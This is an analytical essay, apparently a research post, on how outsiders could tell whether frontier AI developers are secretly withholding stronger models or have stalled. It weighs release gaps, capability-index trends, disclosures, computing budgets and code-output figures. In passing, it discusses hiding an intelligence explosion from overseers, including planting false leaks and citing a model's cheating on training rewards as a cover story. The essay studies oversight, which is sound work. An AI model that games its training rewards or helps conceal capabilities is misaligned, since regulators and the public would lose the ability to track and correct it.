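One commenter on the post doubts the premise, arguing that competition limits how much a company can earn from a small lead because cheaper models can do much of the same work. The commenter also expects AI progress to speed up gradually rather than in one sudden jump, and thinks the evidence so far points away from secrecy.

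Much of what happened in 2026 supports the commenter's last point. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicised results from their strongest unreleased models, which suggests they saw more to gain than to lose by revealing them. People familiar with both companies' internal debates also talked to Axios about the unreleased models. A company whose staff talk that freely would struggle to hide an intelligence explosion, at least until it needed far fewer staff. But outsiders only know about the models that companies or their employees have chosen to discuss, so they can't tell how often secrecy has succeeded.

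A leak might not alert the public either. If a researcher announced that the explosion had begun, the post's author expects that people would dismiss it as more AI hype, and another commenter suggests that a company could spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe a real one. A whistleblower would probably need proof, such as internal messages or logs of the AI's research. Cotra thinks it is very plausible that uneasy employees would let the news out, but doubts that rumours at San Francisco parties would persuade officials in Washington, London or Brussels to take costly action.

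## Which observations can tell withholding from stagnation?

A long gap between releases makes it more likely that something unusual has happened at a developer, but withholding and stagnation produce much the same gap. To tell them apart, outsiders need an observation that is far more likely under one explanation than the other. The most informative observations usually come from the developer, when it shows results from a model the public can't use.

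### How much a six-month gap shows

We can weigh such evidence with Bayes' rule. We start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and scale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a developer with a median release gap of 72 days has released nothing for six months. Before considering the gap, an outsider gives a 70% chance to an ordinary delay, 20% to stagnation and 10% to withholding. If releases are timed randomly, about 18% of an ordinary developer's gaps would be at least this long. The other inputs below are guesses, meant only to illustrate the calculation.

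| | Ordinary delay | Stagnation | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a six-month gap | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the gap | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Chance of a limited release with above-trend results | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Probability after both | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

The gap lowers the probability of an ordinary delay from 70% to 43%. It doubles the probability of stagnation to 41%, but raises that of withholding only to 17%. If the developer released on a more regular schedule, so that an ordinary gap exceeded six months only 2% of the time, the probability of an ordinary delay would fall to 8%. Stagnation would still be 2.4 times as likely as withholding, because the gap barely distinguishes between them.

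In the example, a withholding developer is 20 times as likely as a stalled one to give a few outside companies a model whose results are clearly above the developer's earlier trend. Seeing such a limited release raises the probability of withholding from 17% to 70%. Seeing none is much weaker evidence. It lowers the probability only to 11%, because most withholding developers in the example would not make a limited release.

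The answer depends heavily on the starting guesses. Someone who began with 2% for withholding and 78% for an ordinary delay would reach only 30% for withholding after both observations. The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent under any given explanation, so ten news stories based on the same leak should count as one observation.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides limited releases, outsiders can look at several other things:

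| Observation | If the developer is withholding | If it has stalled | When outsiders can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the next release's jump | On or above the earlier trend | Below the trend | After the gap |
| Response to a rival's launch | Fast and strong | Slow or weak | During the gap, if a rival launches something |
| Limited releases and results from unnamed models | Fairly likely | Unlikely | During the gap |
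| A cheap model that beats the developer's best public one | Plausible | Less likely | During the gap, if cheap models don't count as ending it |
| Computing capacity beyond what public services need | Large | Often large too | During the gap, in principle |

### The size of the next jump

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models were improving by about 13.6 points a year on the company's own capability index. If a developer keeps improving at that pace but releases nothing for six months, its next model should be about 6.8 points better than its last. A smaller gain suggests that progress stalled for a while, and a larger gain suggests that research sped up.

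This test can fail because the developer may release the model it withheld rather than its newest one. The trend line rises by about 1.1 points a month, so a model that was on the line when it was finished is 5.7 points below it if released five months later. A stalled developer's next model could also score that far below the line.

Anthropic's releases in spring 2026 are a good case for the test because the company scored a withheld model and its public models on the same scale. Anthropic introduced the scale in the system card for Mythos Preview. It is a version of Epoch AI's index that draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so models evaluated on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic then fits a line through the scores of the models that set a company record.

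Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line through Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 was also on the trend in May.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it also had a much stronger unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Outsiders knew this because Anthropic told them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a launch-day chart in which Opus 4.7 beat its public competitors but fell short of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's public models were improving at their usual pace, and someone who saw only those models would have concluded that the company was too.

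If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for five months and released it in early September, it would have fallen almost exactly on the old trend line. Outsiders might have seen a long gap before the release, but the jump test would have shown nothing unusual.

A single point above the line also can't show whether progress has become permanently faster. In the system card for its next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reasoned that if each model were speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should be even further above the line than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than the best version of Mythos Preview, but the old line rose by about 2.3 points in the 63 days between the two announcements, so the lead over the line stayed about the same. After Mythos 5.1 showed a similar lead in September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the whole line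 upward once, without making later progress faster.

The choice of baseline matters too. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a faster trend. Someone still using the older trend of 6 points a year would expect a 3-point gain in six months, so an ordinary 7-point gain from a reasoning model would look like the result of a secret breakthrough.

### Why was Mythos Preview above the trend?

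Anthropic's own explanation is human research. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them much. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were sensitive.

Another explanation is that the model was bigger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of the jump, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz thinks this explanation is supported by Opus 4.7 falling on the earlier trend line, since that model shows what Anthropic could do at the usual size. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude releases with less than 10^26 operations. That seems low for a giant model, but a commenter on *backslashN's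 Shortform* (2026) notes that Mythos could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the releases.

Size may not be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 also beat the trend in July. Anthropic scored it at 162.1, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 at 161.3, and noted that it was the first Opus model above the trend line. Anthropic may have applied its research advances to a smaller model, trained Opus 5 on the outputs of Mythos, or made Opus bigger.

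The choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic named as its greatest uncertainty, may also explain part of the jump. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few helped to estimate its score. The estimated acceleration also varies widely with where the trend bends. Progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the bend is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6, though the new slope in the second case depends almost entirely on one model.

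A model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 in June and 159.5 in September, after updating its benchmarks and recalculating the whole scale. That 1.8-point drop is nearly twice the distance between Opus 4.7 and the trend line, although recalculating can move the line too. In May, Anthropic used only 11 evaluations to compare Opus 4.8 with earlier models. Mythos Preview was still ahead on that smaller set, scoring 158.3, compared with 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 154.1 for Opus 4.7.

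*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models for its own internal tests, which would inflate their scores. Outside evidence suggests at least part of the jump was real. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Other capabilities may not have improved as much.

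*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one extra degree does on a thermometer. Whether a model made a "big leap" therefore depends partly on which scale its testers chose.

These disagreements matter a lot for forecasting, but less for deciding whether Anthropic was withholding or stuck. The company had a working model better than its public ones, whether the improvement came from size, human research or both.

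### Answering a rival's launch

A developer with a finished model in reserve can respond quickly when a rival pulls ahead. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. Within two weeks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects, according to press reports. The Information reported that he also promised a new reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Google's launch.

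OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 came out, because the two releases were only 23 days apart and a flagship took much longer than that to train and test in 2025. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for a long time and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for its release that week. So OpenAI had not stalled, but it may not have been withholding anything either.

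A developer that releases a flagship every 56 days, OpenAI's median since GPT-5, nearly always has another in late development. If a rival launches a model on a random day, the chance that the developer's next flagship follows within 23 days is 23/56, or about 41%, even if the developer ignores the rival. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 and only 29 days after GPT-5.1. The short gap between OpenAI's own releases suggests it moved the date forward, though it left an equally short gap between two flagships early in 2026.

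The strength of the response matters as well as its speed. GPT-5.2 was roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro overall. A company with a far better model ready could have taken a clear lead, though it might have preferred to release just enough to keep up.

A slow response is easy to mistake for stagnation. OpenAI seemed to have fallen behind in the summer of 2026 while it was holding back Astra for safety testing. When developers launch models on the same day, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, they may only be choosing when to release finished models.

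Faster development also makes a quick response to a rival weaker evidence of withholding. If companies can put a strong model to work within days of starting to train it, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model, they can respond quickly without having had one waiting.

### Models the public can hear about but not use

Mythos Preview's limited release would have been strong evidence against stagnation even if Anthropic had released nothing else that spring. Results from a model with no public name can provide similar evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not intend to release it. Anthropic withheld this model openly while its public releases continued as usual.

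Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives details from the document behind the story, which covers events up to July 15. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, a little more than a month of progress at the old rate. It stood out much more on CoBench, an internal test in which a model gets a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and must find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

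Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic didn't train it in the broad range of skills a public product needs. If so, a general capability index is a poor way to look for hidden models used mainly for research.

Both leading companies revealed more unreleased models at the end of the year. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pre-training losses that included an unreleased model from that month. Pre-training loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These figures include unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing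 three very strong internal models"). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on general capability.

These charts are stronger evidence against stagnation than for withholding. Anthropic's November model was at most 33 days old at the time of the disclosure and may just have been in normal testing. The August model had been unreleased for at least 95 days, but better models may have replaced it before it was ready. Kaplan also notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and does much to make a raw model useful.

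Developers also choose what to disclose and how to explain it. In 2025, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggested that a company could hide a strong model by saying it had withdrawn it for cheating on its training rewards. OpenAI gave a loosely similar reason for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. There is no evidence that this was a cover story, but OpenAI's public statement alone couldn't show whether it was one. More access helps, but it doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. After its study inside Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence redacted by the company had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

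### A cheap model with a hidden teacher

A stalled developer can distill its best public model into a cheaper one, but the copy will usually be somewhat worse. If a cheap new model beats every model the developer released before it, it may have been distilled from a stronger, unreleased model.

The Flash model that outscored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 fits this pattern. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 described training its Flash models by distillation, so it is reasonable to suspect that the new one was distilled from an unreleased Pro model. Google had a Gemini 4 model in use by November, but outsiders don't know whether a version of it existed when Google trained the Flash model.

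A student model can also surpass its teacher, since further reinforcement learning may improve it after distillation. Better data or training methods can improve a small model without any teacher. Opus 5, which matched Mythos 5, is another case of a model from a supposedly smaller line catching up quickly. If Opus 5 had a teacher, Mythos 5 was an obvious candidate, and outsiders already knew about Mythos 5, so they would have had no reason to infer that Anthropic was hiding another model.

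### Computing capacity that nobody can account for

An outsider could try to estimate a developer's total computing capacity, subtract what it needs to serve customers, and ask what the rest is used for. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers this test but expects it to be very hard in practice, because the public would need to know how much computing each model requires and how heavily customers use it.

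A company could also distort outsiders' estimate of how much computing it has for internal work by serving a smaller model. Suppose it has 100 units of computing, and outsiders think it uses 60 to serve customers and has 40 left for internal work. If it has quietly moved those customers to a distilled model that needs half as much computing, it uses only 30 to serve them and has 70 left.

Estimates of the computing used for training can be just as far off. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that people often overestimate it for the company's models. An outsider who makes this mistake will underestimate how much computing is left for hidden training runs.

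Even a correct estimate of a developer's computing use might not help much in telling withholding from stagnation, because a stalled developer also uses a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went to running models for customers. Some of the rest paid for the reasoning models that soon put OpenAI well ahead of its older work, and some paid for the disappointing Orion runs, but from outside both looked like research spending.

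In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their computing, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If developers published these figures regularly, outsiders could use them to replace the weakest part of the estimate. But an outsider who saw the share of computing used for research rise would still need other evidence to know whether the company was training a much better model or repeating a failed run.

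## Does AI-written code make a developer ship faster?

AI-written code has made some software projects many times faster, but the output of finished products seems to have risen by much less. Fast shipping is also weak evidence of a secret model, because companies using public models now finish some projects in a week or two that used to take months.

### Mollick's inference

On June 19, 2026, the business professor Mollick (2026) wrote that if AI can improve itself "even in a very limited way", AI developers should ship both models and products more often. He counted harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, as products. He wrote that this appeared to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI, and not at other companies that had seemed to be catching up the year before.

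Mollick's observation fits his prediction, but it isn't enough to show that AI is already improving itself at those two companies, because other things can also speed up shipping.

The prediction is more convincing for products than for models. SwiftAlerts points out that a released model doesn't learn between versions, so any self-improvement has to happen through the company's development work. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to write software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in a similar way. Faster coding should shorten most product work. But a new model also has to wait for training runs, chips and safety tests, and a company whose best model is speeding up its research may prefer not to release that model at all.

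The claim that just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were speeding up is only partly right. By SwiftAlerts' count, Anthropic's annual rate of major releases roughly tripled to six by the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's more than doubled to five. But Google's rate had reached four after a burst of releases that spring, and SwiftAlerts' rate of zero for Meta left out Muse Spark. The claim therefore depended on very small differences, some of which came from how SwiftAlerts counted releases.

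### Cowen's extrapolation

In February, the economist Tyler Cowen had drawn a bolder conclusion in Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*. He noted that OpenAI had released a much more powerful version of Codex less than two months after the previous one, although gaps of six months or a year had been common. At that rate, OpenAI could easily make four major updates a year. Cowen supposed that each update would help produce the next, so the gap might shrink to a month by the third update. He thought AI might improve five to ten times as fast once it did most of the programming.

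He started from a single gap of 49 days, close to OpenAI's median of 56 days between flagships since GPT-5. Flagship releases haven't become monthly since then. OpenAI's three flagship gaps after GPT-5.5 were all at least 56 days.

Cowen offered his numbers as an illustration and listed several things that could limit the pace. AI still needed human guidance, lawyers might have to approve each release, and someone had to plan the marketing. Data pipelines, product integration, safety testing, energy and computing power could also cause delays. Safety work did slow OpenAI later that year, as did a government request, which Cowen hadn't listed. The steady gaps between OpenAI's releases are therefore compatible with much faster research inside the company, but they don't support the extrapolation.

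Cowen's argument also moves from more frequent updates to faster improvement, which works only if the updates don't get smaller.

### What else could speed up releases?

If a developer that improves at a steady pace switches from a release every six months to one every two months, each new model is a third as big a step as before. Customers get three times as many releases but the same amount of progress. Segreto's count showed that some of the recent increase in releases came from a switch to smaller upgrades.

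SwiftAlerts lists more funding, better management and a decision to ship more often as other possible causes of faster shipping. Hiring is easy to adjust for if staff numbers are public. If a company triples its product launches while doubling its engineers, launches per engineer have risen by only 50%. Money and chips are harder to separate from AI's contribution, because a company with more money can buy more chips and run more coding agents at once.

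SwiftAlerts also cites two developments that it would expect if AI were improving itself, but both have simpler explanations. The first is that top researchers are changing companies. In the same week as Mollick's post, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, joined OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Such researchers may well prefer companies that ship quickly, but they also speed up the companies they join, whether or not AI is improving itself. The second is more efficient software for running AI chips, such as FlashAttention-4. Its developers share that work openly, so it can't easily explain why two companies would speed up while others didn't.

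Other companies can buy Claude Code and Codex, which is also a problem for the argument. If these tools were enough to make a developer ship faster, Google and Meta should benefit from them or from similar tools of their own. A lasting difference in speed between the companies would need another explanation, such as better management or a stronger model that only one of them can use.

### How much more code does Anthropic produce?

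Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed public figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 80% figure alone is weak evidence of greater speed, because Claude could write 80% of the code while engineers produce the same amount as before. The eightfold figure is more useful, and because it is an amount per engineer, hiring alone can't explain it. Together, the two figures suggest that most of Claude's code is additional. If an engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024 and now merges eight, of which Claude writes 80%, the other 1.6 units still exceed the old total. Those 1.6 units include automatically generated code and some of Claude's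 work that Anthropic failed to identify, so people aren't necessarily typing more.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. The article's introduction compares today's output with the average for 2021 to 2025, but the main text compares it with 2024. These baselines shouldn't give exactly the same multiple, because Anthropic says output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise.

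Even an eightfold increase in useful code would not make products arrive eight times as fast, because writing code is only part of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose writing code took 40% of the time needed to launch a product and is now eight times as fast. The whole project is then about 1.5 times as fast. Instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7. If coding had taken 80% of the time, the project would be 3.3 times as fast.

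Anthropic has run into this limit. As its staff merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck. The company also reports having far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview throughout the second quarter of 2026, so a model the public couldn't use may account for part of the eightfold increase. But code production was rising almost everywhere, so a sharp rise is no longer a distinctive sign of a company with a hidden model. According to Anthropic, developers made about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, on the code-hosting platform GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year at that rate. These figures don't show that GitHub's users sped up more than Anthropic's staff, because they include new users and count commits rather than lines per engineer.

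### A product in a week and a half

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, is the usual example of a product that AI built quickly. It makes Claude Code's abilities easier to use for people who don't program. Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer* describes it as a tool that "wrote itself" in a week and a half while people directed several copies of Claude Code.

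The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* qualifies the build time in its title. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the tool wrote "pretty much" all of Cowork's code. Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, confirmed that the build took a week and a half but said the team had already explored ideas and made prototypes. Claude Code also gave them a large foundation to build on. The Decoder suspects that the week and a half mainly covers the interface. Anthropic launched Cowork as a research preview, with some rough edges.

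The week-and-a-half figure for building Cowork leaves out the early experiments and the later polishing. That is still fast. Companies have always been able to launch unfinished products early, but AI probably made this one usable sooner.

Mythos Preview can't explain how quickly Anthropic built Cowork, because Anthropic's staff first used the model weeks after Cowork launched. Anthropic may have had other unreleased models in January, but nothing about Cowork requires one.

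Work on Cowork continued after its launch. Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers, counted 74 Claude releases in the 52 days from February 1: 15 for Cowork, 28 for Claude Code, 18 for the developer platform and other infrastructure, and 13 for models and the core service. The count comes from staff members' social media feeds rather than official changelogs, and it treats a small feature and a new model as one release each. It covers only one company, so it can't be used to test Mollick's comparison between companies.

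### What companies can do with public tools

If a company without access to a secret model can also ship remarkably fast, speed alone doesn't show that a developer has one. Four projects from 2026 help test this. Three were rewrites of existing software in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and the fourth was a rebuild of a popular framework for making websites.

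| Project | Amount of work | Time | Cost of AI use | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next.js, rebuilt at Cloudflare | 94% of the framework's programming interface | Under a week | About $1,100 | Claude, through the public service |
| Parts of a JavaScript engine | About 25,000 lines of Rust | About two weeks | Not known | Claude Code and Codex |
| GitHub's Copilot agent software | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | About 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | Copilot, probably with public models |
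| Bun | 535,000 lines of Zig, rewritten in Rust | 11 days | About $165,000 | An unreleased Claude Fable 5 for much of the work |

The Next.js project is the clearest example using public tools. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how one engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js by directing Claude through more than 800 sessions. Cloudflare had tried to do this before and failed. The first commit was on February 13, before even Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview.

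Faulkner gives four reasons for the success. Next.js has extensive documentation, which the model had already learned from. It also has thousands of tests, so Claude could check whether the new version behaved correctly. The team could build on Vite, a mature tool that already handled many of the hard parts, and the latest models could keep track of a large codebase. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much worse if any one of these had been missing. Claude still made some wrong changes, and Faulkner made the decisions about design and priorities.

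The JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, was a smaller job with similar advantages. Its developer, quoted by Willison (2026), used hundreds of short prompts and required the new code to produce exactly the same output as the old. They found nothing that had stopped working, and estimated that the work would have taken several months by hand.

GitHub's project was much larger. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) presents it as a rewrite that GitHub couldn't have afforded before AI agents. Toub estimates, in a passage quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub promoted the rewrite as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this description true only in a narrow sense, because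 Toub's colleagues connected the new software to other products and reviewed the work.

GitHub replaced the old software piece by piece through 128 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) notes that the company kept shipping releases throughout. GitHub doesn't train frontier models, but its owner, Microsoft, has sometimes had early access to OpenAI's models, as it did with GPT-4. GitHub is therefore a slightly weaker example than Cloudflare of a company working with public tools.

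Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of his rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs that Claude Code itself runs on. He discloses this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), along with Anthropic's purchase of Bun in December 2025. He merged the new code on May 14, 26 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Bun is therefore not a public-tools case, although people often mention it alongside the others.

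Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern from Zig, Bun's old language, into Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and at least two others checked the result for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. The copies then fixed errors until the code passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

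An outsider who watched Bun's public code change in May and suspected an unreleased model would have been right, but the same suspicion about Cloudflare's project in February would have been wrong. Sumner didn't publish his full account of Bun's rewrite until July. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that he had been reluctant to say much while export controls kept Fable off the market.

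Bun's rewrite and GitHub's project both produced about 800,000 lines of Rust, but Bun's took 11 days and GitHub's took more than 100. The unreleased model used for Bun may have contributed to the difference, but the teams also worked differently. Sumner replaced everything at once, with dozens of agents running day and night, while GitHub replaced its software gradually as colleagues kept adding features to it. To measure the model's contribution, someone would have to give both models the same job, with the same tests and number of agents.

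All four projects also had an existing product to copy, so the teams already knew what the software should do and had tests to check whether it did. A company designing a new product has to work out what customers want, which it can't learn from an existing test suite.

### Did more code become more finished products?

Anthropic builds Claude Code with Claude Code, and the tool's changelog is a useful record of what customers receive. The software company Bonsai analysed eighteen months of entries and found that the number of releases per month barely changed, while the number of changes listed in each release rose thirteenfold. Someone testing Mollick's prediction by counting releases would have missed almost all of this increase.

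Most of the changes are now fixes. Since February 2026, at least 56% of the entries have begun with "fixed", while the share beginning with "added" fell from 41% in July 2025 to between 6% and 10% by mid-2026. If the thirteenfold increase in total changes starts from about the July level, the number of additions per release has roughly doubled or tripled. The entries also vary in size, and Anthropic may have started listing more minor changes.

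The large number of fixes could mean that AI makes more mistakes that need repairing, or that it lets the company fix old problems nobody had time for. Both are probably happening. Anthropic reports one clear case of the second, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 and cut one class of errors in the company's developer service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Customers would notice that the service fails less often, but a count of new products wouldn't include these fixes.

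Anthropic's release notes also show why dates alone aren't enough to judge how fast a developer ships. From November 5 to 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced three things: new security controls for large companies, a way to track spending by project, and Claude Meetings, which lets Claude join video calls and take notes. But the spending tracker, Claude Meetings and several of the security features were in beta, meaning customers could use them before the company considered them finished.

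Version numbers are even less informative, because they don't measure how much changed and a company can skip some. Claude Code went from version 2.1.181 on June 17 to 2.1.335 by December 3, according to Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026). That is 154 version numbers in 169 days, or nearly one a day.

Microsoft has published unusually detailed results from using GitHub's coding agent on the core of .NET, where mistakes matter a great deal because the platform runs many companies' software. Microsoft began using the agent there in May 2025. Over ten months, the agent submitted 878 pull requests and the team merged 535 of them, according to a summary by the developer news site daily.dev. The reported success rate was 67.9%, which presumably excludes requests still awaiting a decision.

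The agent did best on cleanup, where 84.7% of its attempts succeeded, and worst on making software run faster, at 54.5%. Better setup instructions raised its overall success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so some of the improvement came from people learning to use the agent. As at Anthropic, the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it.

About two-thirds of the lines the agent added to .NET were tests rather than product code. Tests are valuable, but counting them can make output seem to grow much faster than what customers get. If an engineer's total output rises eightfold while the share devoted to tests rises from one-third to two-thirds, the amount of product code rises only fourfold. The .NET team also found that AI-written tests can treat a program's mistakes as correct behaviour, so more tests don't always mean more reliable software.

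Broader studies from 2025 found a similar gap between activity and results. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox*. Those on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed 21% more tasks, and reviews took 91% longer. In *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, Google's DORA research group surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers and found that greater AI use went with faster delivery but less stable software. Neither study shows that AI caused these differences, and both came out before the much stronger coding agents of 2026.

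Quality does seem to have improved since then. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by May 2026, though some disagreed. Anthropic also checked past failures of its chatbot service and estimated that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them before those bugs reached customers.

Bun is one of the few large AI-written projects with public figures for both improvements and failures. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team fixed, and by July the new version had also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner merged the code after 11 days but was not yet willing to release it. The new version first reached users on June 17, when Claude Code began running on it, and according to Willison (2026), "barely anyone noticed". The 34-day wait after the merge was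 about three times as long as the rewrite itself.

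## Does faster shipping show that AI research itself has sped up?

Faster shipping doesn't show that AI research has sped up, because a company can write code and launch products much faster while its models keep improving at the old pace. Google DeepMind said roughly this about itself in October 2026. METR looked at internal data from Anthropic and concluded that research there had probably sped up, to about twice its old pace, but the public can't see most of the evidence.

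### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Amdahl's law limits research just as it limits product launches. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the job, which includes choosing what to try and interpreting the results, would take as long as before.

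Research also needs computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply. AI researchers test most ideas by training models and seeing whether the ideas help. Suppose an experiment used to take one day to program and three days to run. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the experiment takes a little over three days instead of four. The researcher could spend the saved time preparing more experiments, but running them all at once requires more chips.

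Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The pace of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where research compute is the computing power available for experiments. If researchers become twice as productive but get no more chips, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. To double the pace without more chips, they would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

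Software progress is only part of what makes models better, since developers also train them with more computing power and buy more data. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, which makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

In July 2026, the METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff were doing, given that they merged eight times as much code as before. Kwa expressed this as researcher uplift, where an uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone probably gave an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

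That is higher than Amdahl's law allows if coding is half the job, but the amount of code produced gives reason to doubt that the law applies. The law assumes that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. If they originally spent half their time on other work, they could at most double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code as before. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. Either much of the new code does little for research, or extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best.

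Kwa's main calculation is based on the second view. In its simplest form, it multiplies the square root of code by the square root of all other work to get research output, because coding and other work each took about half of researchers' time before AI. If the amount of code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

A more general version lets the ease of substitution vary. Economists measure it with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is zero when the proportions are fixed and rises as one kind of work becomes a better replacement for the other. If *s* is how many times faster coding becomes per hour and researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

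uplift *U* = (0.5 × *s*^(*σ*−1) + 0.5)^(1/(*σ*−1))

increase in code = *s*^*σ* × *U*^(1−*σ*)

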